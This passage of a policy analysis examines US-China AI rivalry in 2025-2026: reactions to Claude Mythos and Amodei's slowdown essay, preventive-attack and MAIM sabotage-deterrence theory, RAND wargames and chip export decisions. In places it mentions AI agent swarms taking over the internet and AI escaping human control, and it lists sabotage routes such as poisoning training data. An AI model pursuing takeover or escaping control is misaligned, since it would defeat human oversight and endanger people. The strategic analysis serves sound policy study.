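When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it first gave the model to selected organisations, mainly American ones, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic presented this as a defensive step, but the flaws such a model finds can also be exploited, and Chinese banks and ministries use some of the same software. A Chinese official could reasonably have worried that Americans would learn of weaknesses in Chinese systems first.

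Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match the model, and Z.ai said in August that it had done so. The Wall Street Journal article that reported this pressure, republished by Mint, does not say who applied it or whether officials offered the companies chips or money. Developing such a model usually takes months, so Z.ai was probably already working on something similar in April, and the government may have changed the company's priorities more than its direction.

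China's response was defensive too, if it was meant to find the flaws in Chinese systems before the Americans did. To Washington, it would have looked like a rival acquiring a tool for breaking into American power stations. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive measures look alike with this technology, and neither government could have shown the other which it intended.

The episode also reverses the roles of January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 surprised the Americans. Beijing's alarm suggests that it had underestimated how soon an American company would have such a model. If the Journal is right, the Chinese government asked companies for a particular capability, which was a more direct response than Washington's to R1. An American model's abilities were enough to prompt this reaction, without any American politician talking about a race.

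### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. A worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

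Amodei argued that democracies slowing down by themselves could give up no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). A bigger lead would therefore allow a longer pause, and Amodei wanted to protect that lead. The proposed measures included banning sales to China of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and cracking down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

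China's foreign ministry replied two days later. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. Some reports say the ministry also called the essay a "Cold War playbook", but that phrase seems to come from an editorial in *Global Times*, a state tabloid usually more combative than the diplomats.

The newspaper thought the order of Amodei's steps revealed their purpose. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) summarises the editorial as saying that the plan was to "strangle" China's AI first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. The newspaper also objected to the campaign against distillation and even to better protection of American companies' models against theft. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*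 (2026), Chinese critics attributed the proposals to Anthropic's business interests.

The editorial had the order right, but Amodei had stated it openly, so the agenda was hardly hidden. Suspicion of a financial motive is understandable, because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and competes with Chinese companies. But Amodei had been arguing for export controls since at least January 2025, long before he called for a slowdown. Anyone who thinks the safety argument was invented to justify the controls also has to explain why a company would ask for limits on its own main product.

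Kydd's theory of costly signals may explain why the offer did not reassure Beijing. Under Amodei's plan, the pause would last only as long as the American lead, and the chip controls would keep adding to that lead. A government that wanted to dominate China would give up little by accepting those terms, so accepting them would not prove good intentions. Amodei saw the limit on the pause as a basic precaution. He argued that a longer pause would let Chinese projects pull ahead, and that they would take greater risks with safety.

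Amodei also could not offer anything on Washington's behalf. President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down, saying that the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Beijing therefore had no American slowdown to consider, but many of the chip controls already existed. Chinese officials had good reason to take the essay's threats more seriously than its offer, though it would have been a mistake to treat the essay as American policy.

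Americans could interpret the Chinese reply just as negatively. Amodei told CBS that the hardest problem with slowing down was that China might not do the same, and Guo gave no sign that it would. But a country that thinks it is behind has an innocent reason to distrust a rival's call for everyone to slow down. Another possible reason, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Journal, is that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. Chinese researchers who have not seen such behaviour may find it easier to believe that Amodei was exaggerating.

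### Chen Yixin's article

The day after Amodei's essay, a magazine of China's internet regulator published a long article on AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen did not mention the calls for a slowdown, and The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing, although it was easy to read Chen's article as a reply.

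Chen lists six risks. Hostile forces could use faked videos and automated accounts to turn people against the Party. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, and it helps foreign spies gather Chinese data. Countries with a lead in AI could use it to hold others back. Companies' systems are developing faster than the law, and armies with better algorithms will have the advantage in war. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* points out that Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, when discussing cyberattacks. Anthropic released Claude Mythos for defence, but the minister presents it as an example of the threat to China.

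The fourth risk comes closest to a fear of falling behind. Chen writes that "certain countries" use their advantages in theory, models and computing power to blacklist companies, control technology and build closed systems in the name of national security. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* takes this as criticism of the United States. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen's remedies include more research on chips and software, new laws and a system to monitor AI risks. On this view, China becomes safer partly by depending less on American technology. An American official who thinks Chinese chips make the United States less safe would see the same research as a threat.

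Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in World Journal, concluded that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries and that Chen was drawing a red line before talks with Washington. The first conclusion fits the article well, but the second is a guess about timing, and much of the article repeats older policy. In its opening pages, translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls for nationwide mobilisation of resources, self-reliance and an emphasis on applications. Xi had used all three phrases in April 2025, a year before Mythos appeared (China Daily, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI*, 2025).

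### Is American race talk self-fulfilling?

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes how talk of a race could bring one about, as Rendall and colleagues fear. In Xiao's account, the race story leads officials on both sides to interpret defensive measures as offensive, and their reactions then appear to confirm the story. Testing this claim means separating the effects of American talk about a race from those of American chip restrictions and the release of better American models, since any of the three could have influenced Beijing.

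The order of events helps with some of the main Chinese policies.

| Chinese policy | American move before it | Earlier Chinese origin | Likely effect of the American move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, set in 2017 | An American AI strategy in 2016 | Decades of science planning | Small |
| Third national chip fund, May 2024 | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | First fund, 2014 | More money for an old policy |
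| Ban on selling gallium and germanium to the US, December 2024 | New chip controls the day before | Export licences, 2023 | Direct retaliation |
| AI+ targets, August 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The premier announced AI+ in March 2024 | Small |
| Pressure on companies to match Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic's release of Mythos | None known | Direct reaction |

The chip controls have had the clearest lasting effect. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but its AI companies preferred Nvidia's products and bought them while they could. The controls gave those companies a reason to buy from Huawei. China's third chip fund was worth about 344 billion yuan, roughly as much as the first two together. China might have spent that much anyway, but the change in what companies bought is hard to explain without the controls.

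American restrictions do not guarantee Chinese progress, however. Cai says that they raise costs at first, may encourage Chinese substitutes after some years, and could leave China further behind if its companies only duplicate each other's inferior products. Cai expects further restrictions to lead Chinese companies to try to build a worldwide following for open models instead of chasing closed American ones.

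There is much less evidence that talk alone pushed China towards AGI. If it had, one might expect a state AGI programme to have appeared after the commission's proposal of November 2024 or the American plan of July 2025, which had "Winning the Race" in its title. Nobody has yet found one, and Beijing instead set targets for how widely people use AI. However, two years may be too short a test, and a secret programme would not be visible.

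More plausibly, race talk makes it harder to stop a competition that began for other reasons. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked for China's cooperation in the same essay, and *Global Times* used the warning to dismiss the request. But this is only one newspaper's response, and the two governments were still preparing to discuss AI safety that month. The newspaper might also have rejected a friendlier essay.

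The best evidence that American talk was a cause of Chinese policy would be internal Chinese documents in which officials justify a new programme by citing American statements. Soviet records later helped historians understand Stalin's decision on Korea, but comparable Chinese records are unlikely to become available soon. Until then, outsiders can look for a Chinese policy that breaks with earlier plans shortly after an American statement, while neither the technology nor the controls have changed. The push to match Mythos does not meet these conditions, because the technology had changed.

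When Washington eased its controls and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, Chinese officials limited imports. If the controls had been the only reason for China's chip programme, officials should have welcomed the chip. They may have expected Washington to change its mind again, in which case the old controls were still influencing them. Or the programme may have gained supporters who would back it even without a foreign threat, as the American programmes of the 1940s and 1950s did.

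### Whether Beijing would compete anyway

Chinese officials believe that the United States wants to stay ahead in AI and keep China behind, and they may be right. Jake Sullivan said so in 2022, and Anthropic has written that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Cai finds the same aim in three administrations from both parties. If the officials are right, better communication would not remove the rivalry, because they already understand what the United States wants.

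China also had its own reasons to compete. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces China's faith in technology to Deng Xiaoping, who made science the centre of his modernisation programme after 1978, and to an older memory of foreign invasion and internal collapse. In April 2016, before Trump's first election, Xi said China's greatest hidden danger was its dependence on others for core internet technology. Bequelin adds that current American pressure also shapes how China approaches AI.

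In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian comes close to this view when discussing military AI. Qi says fear drives both countries, as each reacts to the other's new weapons, and warns that they could "win the race but lose security". But Qi says their predicament is "not simply" a security dilemma, because each also wants to use AI to change things in its own favour. If so, reassurance would help less than the spiral model suggests.

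This makes a strong case that China would compete in AI whatever Washington said, but it does not show that China would try to build AGI first. Chinese observers are right that America wants to lead, but Lu seems to overestimate how long and how deliberately Washington has pursued AGI, and *Global Times* probably underestimates how frightened some American researchers are.

American actions can still matter under the contrary reading. The chip controls changed what Chinese companies bought, and Mythos changed what the government asked of them. Beijing would have had to respond to both even if no American politician had used the word "race" since 2017.

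## 2025 and 2026: whether fear of a breakthrough could lead to sabotage or attack

When Claude Mythos alarmed Beijing in 2026, the Chinese government pressed companies to match it. A government that expected a rival to gain something it could never match might try to stop the rival instead. Political scientists call this a preventive attack because it is meant to keep the rival from becoming more dangerous later. Karl Mueller of RAND, a contributor to the Perry World House volume of September 2025, considers it the most relevant route from a race for AGI to war.

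### The steps from belief to attack

A government would have to believe several things before it attacked, and it could be wrong about any of them.

| Belief | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The rival will soon have AGI or superintelligence | The project is years from success, or has another purpose |
| This would give the rival a decisive advantage | Nuclear weapons would still deter the rival, or others could catch up |
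| Waiting would make the rival harder to stop | The government could still act later |
| An attack would work | The rival has spare data centres, or copies of its models |
| The consequences would be better than domination | The rival would retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons |

A government that overestimates its rival's ambition will think the rival is closer to success and that there is little time to act. Fear gives it a motive to use force, but as Mueller stresses, leaders must also decide that force is a good way to deal with what they fear, and they usually decide that it isn't.

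The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, and Iraq then began a larger, secret programme. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Their main stated reason was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The 2003 war shows that an over-estimate can lead to a preventive attack, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do.

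An example with invented numbers can show which kind of attack an over-estimate makes more likely. Suppose a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100. Secret sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the rival and carries a loss of 3, allowing for the risk of discovery. A missile strike has an 80 per cent chance and carries a loss of 40. If p is the probability that the rival will gain a decisive advantage unless stopped, the government's average gain is 30p − 3 from sabotage and 80p − 40 from a missile strike. Sabotage is worth trying once p is above 10 per cent, but a missile strike is the better choice only above 74 per cent.

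A government that put p at 30 per cent when it was really 5 per cent would therefore sabotage a harmless project but not bomb it. Mueller makes a similar point without the numbers, arguing that a state with little to lose from an attack has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. So a moderate over-estimate is much more likely to lead to hacking than to missile strikes, although the victim of the hacking may retaliate.

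### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation), Eric Schmidt (chair of the 2021 commission on AI) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) want to turn this danger into a source of stability. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because a rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. Each state should therefore expect others to disable any project that seemed likely to succeed, and so should not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

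They set out the possible attacks in order of gravity:

1. spying on developers' messages, phones and offices;
2. secretly corrupting the training data or the model, or making chips fail more often;
3. openly hacking data centres or the power stations that supply them;
4. firing missiles at those sites;
5. threatening or attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think missiles would probably be unnecessary, and they doubt that a state could protect a large project. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it. For the same reasons they oppose an American AGI Manhattan Project, even though Schmidt and Wang had both warned Washington about Chinese competition. They argue that satellites would easily spot such a project and that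 China would not wait for it to finish.

The threat works only if each side knows roughly what the other is building and how far it has got. Most data centres run ordinary services, and attacking one of those would not prevent a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to open sites to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to the rules. They also want states to agree in advance on what each level of attack means and to place large data centres far from cities. If these arrangements worked, they might produce a long stalemate in which nobody built superintelligence.

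Overestimating a rival's ambitions would turn this deterrent into a cause of conflict. Suppose a Chinese cluster were training models for hospitals and factories, and Washington mistook the project for a bid for superintelligence and sabotaged it. Beijing, knowing the project was harmless, would have good reason to conclude that the United States wanted to hold back China's economy. It would probably hide its next project, which might strengthen American suspicions.

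Deterrence would fail unnoticed if a state underestimated how close its rival was to a breakthrough. The state would not threaten the project, and the rival might go ahead because nobody seemed to object. If the state discovered its mistake only a few weeks before the breakthrough, slow methods such as corrupting training data might not work in time, and it would have to choose between a missile strike and giving in. The developer can also misjudge its rival's fear. It may think that everyone sees its project as commercial, and learn otherwise only when the rival sabotages its power station.

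Secret sabotage would also make the evidence less reliable. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it helps attackers avoid detection. But a state could also blame a rival for a fault in its own software, and the saboteur could not be sure whether the attack had worked or the project had stalled on its own. James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House volume, thinks that similar doubts about military systems might even help to keep the peace, since a commander who can't trust the equipment is less likely to start a conflict.

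Critics doubt that the threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a state would need to disable only the few clusters capable of training the most advanced models. That reply answers the objection about numbers better than the one about timing, because an agreed ladder of attacks would help a state understand what a cyberattack meant but not decide when to launch one.

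Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may make it so much easier to detect intruders and repair software that sabotage stops working. Governments would then have only missiles left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. In the example above, a government that could use sabotage would rely on it until p reached 74 per cent and fire missiles only above that. Without sabotage, it would do nothing while p was below 50 per cent and fire missiles above that. Better security would therefore prevent many small attacks but make a large one more likely when a government was fairly sure, but not certain, that its rival was about to win.

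### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Much of the fear depends on the idea that AGI could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. If it could not, a state that came second in the race would still be safe from conquest and would have much less reason to attack. Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that AGI is unlikely to do this, and he intends the argument to cover superintelligence too.

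Nuclear weapons let a weak country destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea can deter an invasion by the United States despite its tiny economy. Fearon compares such a conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so how much a country cares can matter as much as how strong it is. A country with AGI could grow much richer and build far better drones but still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

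To change this, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at about the same time. Thousands of machines would have to work on the first attempt, since nobody can rehearse such an attack in full, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. A perfect defence seems harder still, because a country that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle in small bombs or send them by sea. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences.

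Fearon concludes that fear of China reaching AGI first does not justify panic, an all-out race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about AGI helping terrorists make biological weapons. But his argument applies to countries whose nuclear forces are well prepared, and he accepts that AGI could weaken those forces until their owners adapted. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, have a nuclear deterrent only if an ally provides one. Being able to deter an invasion also does not protect a country from economic decline or constant hacking.

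Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon too quickly sets aside superintelligence on the grounds that nobody can say what it would do, since a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. The warning is reasonable, but it cannot show that AGI would defeat nuclear weapons, and a government that took it as proof could justify attacking almost any project.

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may think otherwise. Mueller mainly argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AGI, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders thought an American system would soon be able to find all their submarines, they would have the same motive to attack as if it could. Leaders who wrongly thought AGI harmless would not attack a project that was about to give a rival control over them.

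Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three approaches. First, a state can protect its projects by guarding them, hiding them or building spares. Second, it can threaten to retaliate, but this works badly against secret sabotage because the state may not know whom to punish. A threat to respond in kind may also fail to deter a rival that is losing the race, since that rival may gladly accept damage to its own weaker AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's. Third, a state can reassure its rival by sharing technology or being open about its work. Mueller notes that these approaches can conflict, since a state cannot both protect its projects well and reassure its rival by leaving them vulnerable.

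Mueller thinks deterrence will probably hold in most cases, because leaders rarely take large risks with war knowingly. China may also not want to stop American progress. If it plans to copy American breakthroughs and put them to use faster, as several analysts believe, bombing the laboratories would destroy what it hopes to copy. An American planner who assumed China was desperate to be first would probably overestimate the danger of such an attack and underestimate that of espionage.

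### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the Perry World House volume about which period is most dangerous. Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks it is the long period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

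Kreps therefore argues that a faster move to AGI could make the world safer, provided governments could track each other's progress through signs such as test results and the size of computing clusters. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. If several governments used such simulations, they might at least agree on which steps were likely to lead to war.

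Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger. Companies already cut corners to keep up with each other, and the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax some safeguards if competitors do. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. Governments had years during the Cold War to work out the rules of deterrence and set up ways to talk to each other, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than any human can intervene.

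Kreps's argument for speed holds only if a faster race shortens the period of uncertainty by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk of war. She and Brundage differ on this, and neither has evidence that could settle it. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the total risk is about 33 per cent over twenty years and about 10 per cent over five. But if hurrying raises the yearly risk to 8 per cent, five years are about as dangerous as twenty slower ones.

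Kreps and Brundage also expect AGI at very different times. Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, little of the uncertain period is left to shorten.

Kreps's proposal is also weakest on ambition, which test results and electricity use do not reveal. Kreps admits that China might prefer secrecy, and that a state could lose out if it were open and its rival were not. A race gives both sides more reason to hide their work, so they may not be able to have both speed and openness.

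Brundage proposes that countries agree on minimum safety and security standards, check that everyone complies, and punish violations, in extreme cases with the threat of military action by a group of states. This seems close to what Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but Brundage sees a difference in that the threat would be a response to the breach of a known rule. Governments could still make mistakes, but they could enforce the rule by checking what a rival had done, without guessing what it wanted.

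### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the usual assumptions behind racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments know it. They argue that a Chinese government that cared about survival would then have reason to attack an American project before it finished, perhaps with hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. China could find a motive in public statements, without any spying. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's 2024 hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

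Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might hide how far it had got. They think this unlikely, because such a project would need enormous amounts of electricity, many chips and well-known researchers.
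- China might expect to win. But it would expect this only if the race were very close, and then the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Good security would not solve the problem either. The United States gains little by racing if China can keep up by stealing American research, but if security prevents the theft, China may decide that it has to attack.

Their answer to the case in which China is unaware seems too quick. Aschenbrenner expected China to become aware later, so someone who agrees with him could want to build a lead now. The danger would come when China did become aware and found itself far behind. Their argument also applies only to superintelligence that arrives in a sudden leap. If AI improves gradually and followers can keep up, there is much less reason either to attack or to race.

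Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the US decision to build superintelligence depends on a belief about China. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not, and considers that equally disastrous, so it builds. If the true chance of China building it were 5 per cent, then even without any attack, the United States would have accepted a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to avoid one half as large.

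They think cooperation is possible because they see the contest as a trust dilemma, like the Stag Hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Trust looks very easy here, mainly because racing alone is worth so little. If racing alone were worth 8, the chance would have to be above one in three.

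### When disbelief keeps the peace

Underestimating AI may make an attack less likely. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. Such leaders may fail to prepare for an AI that escapes human control, but they are also unlikely to start a war over one. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They expect this would change if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They add that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous.

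China may now have excellent information about an American AI project and still not be alarmed by it. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Beijing will probably follow American projects closely, and American companies probably could not keep it out. But the paper also notes that skepticism that language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in America.

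This creates a problem for deterrence by sabotage, which requires both governments to believe in superintelligence and to know that the other does. An American who wanted MAIM to work would try to convince Beijing that the danger was real. But Mueller advises Washington to avoid overselling what AGI could do while it is ahead, because its claims could frighten a rival into acting. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a similar dilemma for people who advise governments on AI: explaining how powerful it may become may make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet leaves leaders unprepared. It is probably too late to keep quiet, since American companies advertise their hopes for superintelligence and *Qiushi* has already warned its readers of an intelligence explosion.

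The most direct research on the likelihood of an attack is fairly reassuring. Burdette and Demelash judged war over AGI unlikely in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper of May 2025. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and again finds the probability of war low. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

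That is the opposite of the usual fear, which is that the country that is behind will attack. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI would know that it worked, while a country that was behind would have to go to war over a forecast. The country with AGI might also expect its new weapons to protect it from retaliation. If so, the more dangerous mistake might be for the United States, after building AGI first, to overestimate how quickly China would catch up. However, the finding is a judgement based on theory and earlier wars, because no country has yet had AGI.

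### The "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND has also asked people to act out such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game called "Two Moonshots", in which players advised an imaginary American president in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. The players were probably similar to the 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts whom Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) recruited for ten runs of a later game in the same series, about a virus designed with AI.

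The game began with a report from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is about seven times what the Bank of China has promised the whole AI industry per year. In the second round, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

Players questioned whether a 12-month timetable was realistic and whether the company really had AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to judge both for itself. They often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data, all of which are among the less escalatory options.

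The players then disagreed about how to respond, depending on what they believed AGI would do. Those who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

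This fits Mueller's claim that expectations about AGI matter more than its real effects, since everyone in a game had received the same report. But six runs of a role-play can't show what a president would do. The players risked nothing, had hours to make a decision that might take weeks, and never faced the real Chinese government. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, says its purpose is to prepare people rather than to predict events.

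The game also told players that China's leaders had decided to race, which is the hardest fact to establish in reality. Players could doubt the timetable, but the story continued as if the decision were real. To test how well officials cope with an overestimate, RAND could make the intelligence report false in half of the runs, tell the players only afterwards, and count how many had recommended an irreversible action.

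## 2025 and 2026: how American policy can allow for both errors

RAND told the players of its game that China had decided to race. Real officials can't be sure of that, so they have to weigh each policy's downsides both if China is trying to reach AGI first and if it is not.

### Acceleration under the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 measures and no target for building AGI. Agencies are to speed up permits for data centres and power supplies, remove rules that slow AI development, steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws, and help American companies sell chips and models abroad.

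If China turns out not to be racing, some of these measures will be much harder to justify than others. A power station built in a hurry can still supply hospitals and steelworks, but dropping a safety rule is worthwhile only if the time saved matters. Suppose a testing rule delayed every American release by a month. On Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lag, China would then be six months behind, and the gap would shrink no further as long as the rule held up only releases and not the training of the next model. Someone who thinks a small lead could be decisive may still object to losing that month. But if China is not racing, scrapping the rule gains the United States very little and leaves it with accidents that testing would have prevented.

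There is little sign that the plan provoked Beijing, which had announced its AI+ policy the year before. Two of the plan's less noticed measures direct agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and to compare how far American and rival security services have adopted AI. The findings could show whether the two countries are in fact in a race.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 capped the sales at half the volume sold to American customers. The H200 has more than six times the raw calculating speed of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, though Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are faster still.

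Supporters of the sales, including Nvidia and David Sacks, argued that Chinese developers who used American chips would remain dependent on them, and that Huawei would lose the customers it needed to improve its own chips. Trump made a similar point in November 2026, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Opponents replied that Chinese laboratories lack computing power more than anything else. The US government cannot control whether an exported chip runs a hospital's software or trains a frontier model, and the buyer can change its use later.

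Selling the chips is the worse mistake if China is racing, because chips are the scarcest thing the race requires. The cap limits that harm but does not remove it. If China is not racing, refusing to sell costs Nvidia revenue, sends customers to Huawei and gives Beijing another reason to think that Washington wants to hold back its whole economy.

Neither harm has been large so far, because China has bought few of the H200 chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips. China's reluctance is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because Chinese companies could also rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department tightened its controls on 16 November 2026 to stop this, according to CNA's *Warm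 embrace, fragile truce*. If the new rule works and Beijing still discourages H200 imports, that will be much better evidence that China is in no hurry.

A limited offer of older chips could therefore test China's ambitions, but only if Beijing believes the offer will last. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, added the H200 in December and closed the overseas route eleven months later. Trump has since suggested that Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. After these changes, a Chinese planner might refuse American chips whatever China's plans for AGI. The changes also undermine the American arguments for both selling chips and withholding them, because buyers will not come to depend on a supply they cannot trust, and each period of open sales weakens a policy of denial.

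The November controls came two days before Trump landed in China for a summit. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also about to expire. On 1 December the ministry called the new rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reports. Washington may have good reasons for the rules, but the rules will not persuade Beijing that it wants only security.

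### Diffusion, security and safety

CNAS advises Washington to balance its near-term and long-term bets on AI, which means helping hospitals, factories and government offices use existing models as well as paying for research towards AGI. If China's main aim is diffusion, an America that had concentrated on AGI would have fallen behind in adoption. If China is racing to AGI, wider use of AI at home still brings in revenue and prepares American institutions to use a more powerful system when one arrives. Beijing would also be very unlikely to mistake civilian adoption for the start of a race, though it might misread adoption by the Pentagon. The drawback is that chips used to run a hospital's software are not available to train the next model.

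Protecting models against theft requires even less knowledge of China's aims. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* counted 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain them. If China is racing, a single theft could wipe out a lead that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so acceleration without security partly helps the rival's programme. Even if China is not racing, the weights still need protection from criminals and other governments. That protection is expensive and slows researchers down. It also hides American work from Chinese analysts, who may assume the worst about it, and if Katzke and Futerman are right, China would have more reason to attack once it could no longer catch up by theft. That danger seems remote while Chinese companies can follow within months by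 legal means.

Safety research looks like the easiest choice, because an AI that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it and whether or not there was a race. The administration has begun asking companies for more of it. On 3 December 2026, officials met six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

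Even so, safety research can leave both countries worse off. In the RAND game, using the earlier invented numbers, two countries facing a shared danger of 3 could both hold their pace and receive 7 each. If research cut the danger to 1, it would no longer deter them from racing. Each would do better by accelerating, and both would end up with 6. If they had already been racing, though, the same research would have raised their payoffs from 4 to 6. Safety work is most clearly worthwhile when the race has already begun. Otherwise, it needs to be paired with an agreement on restraint.

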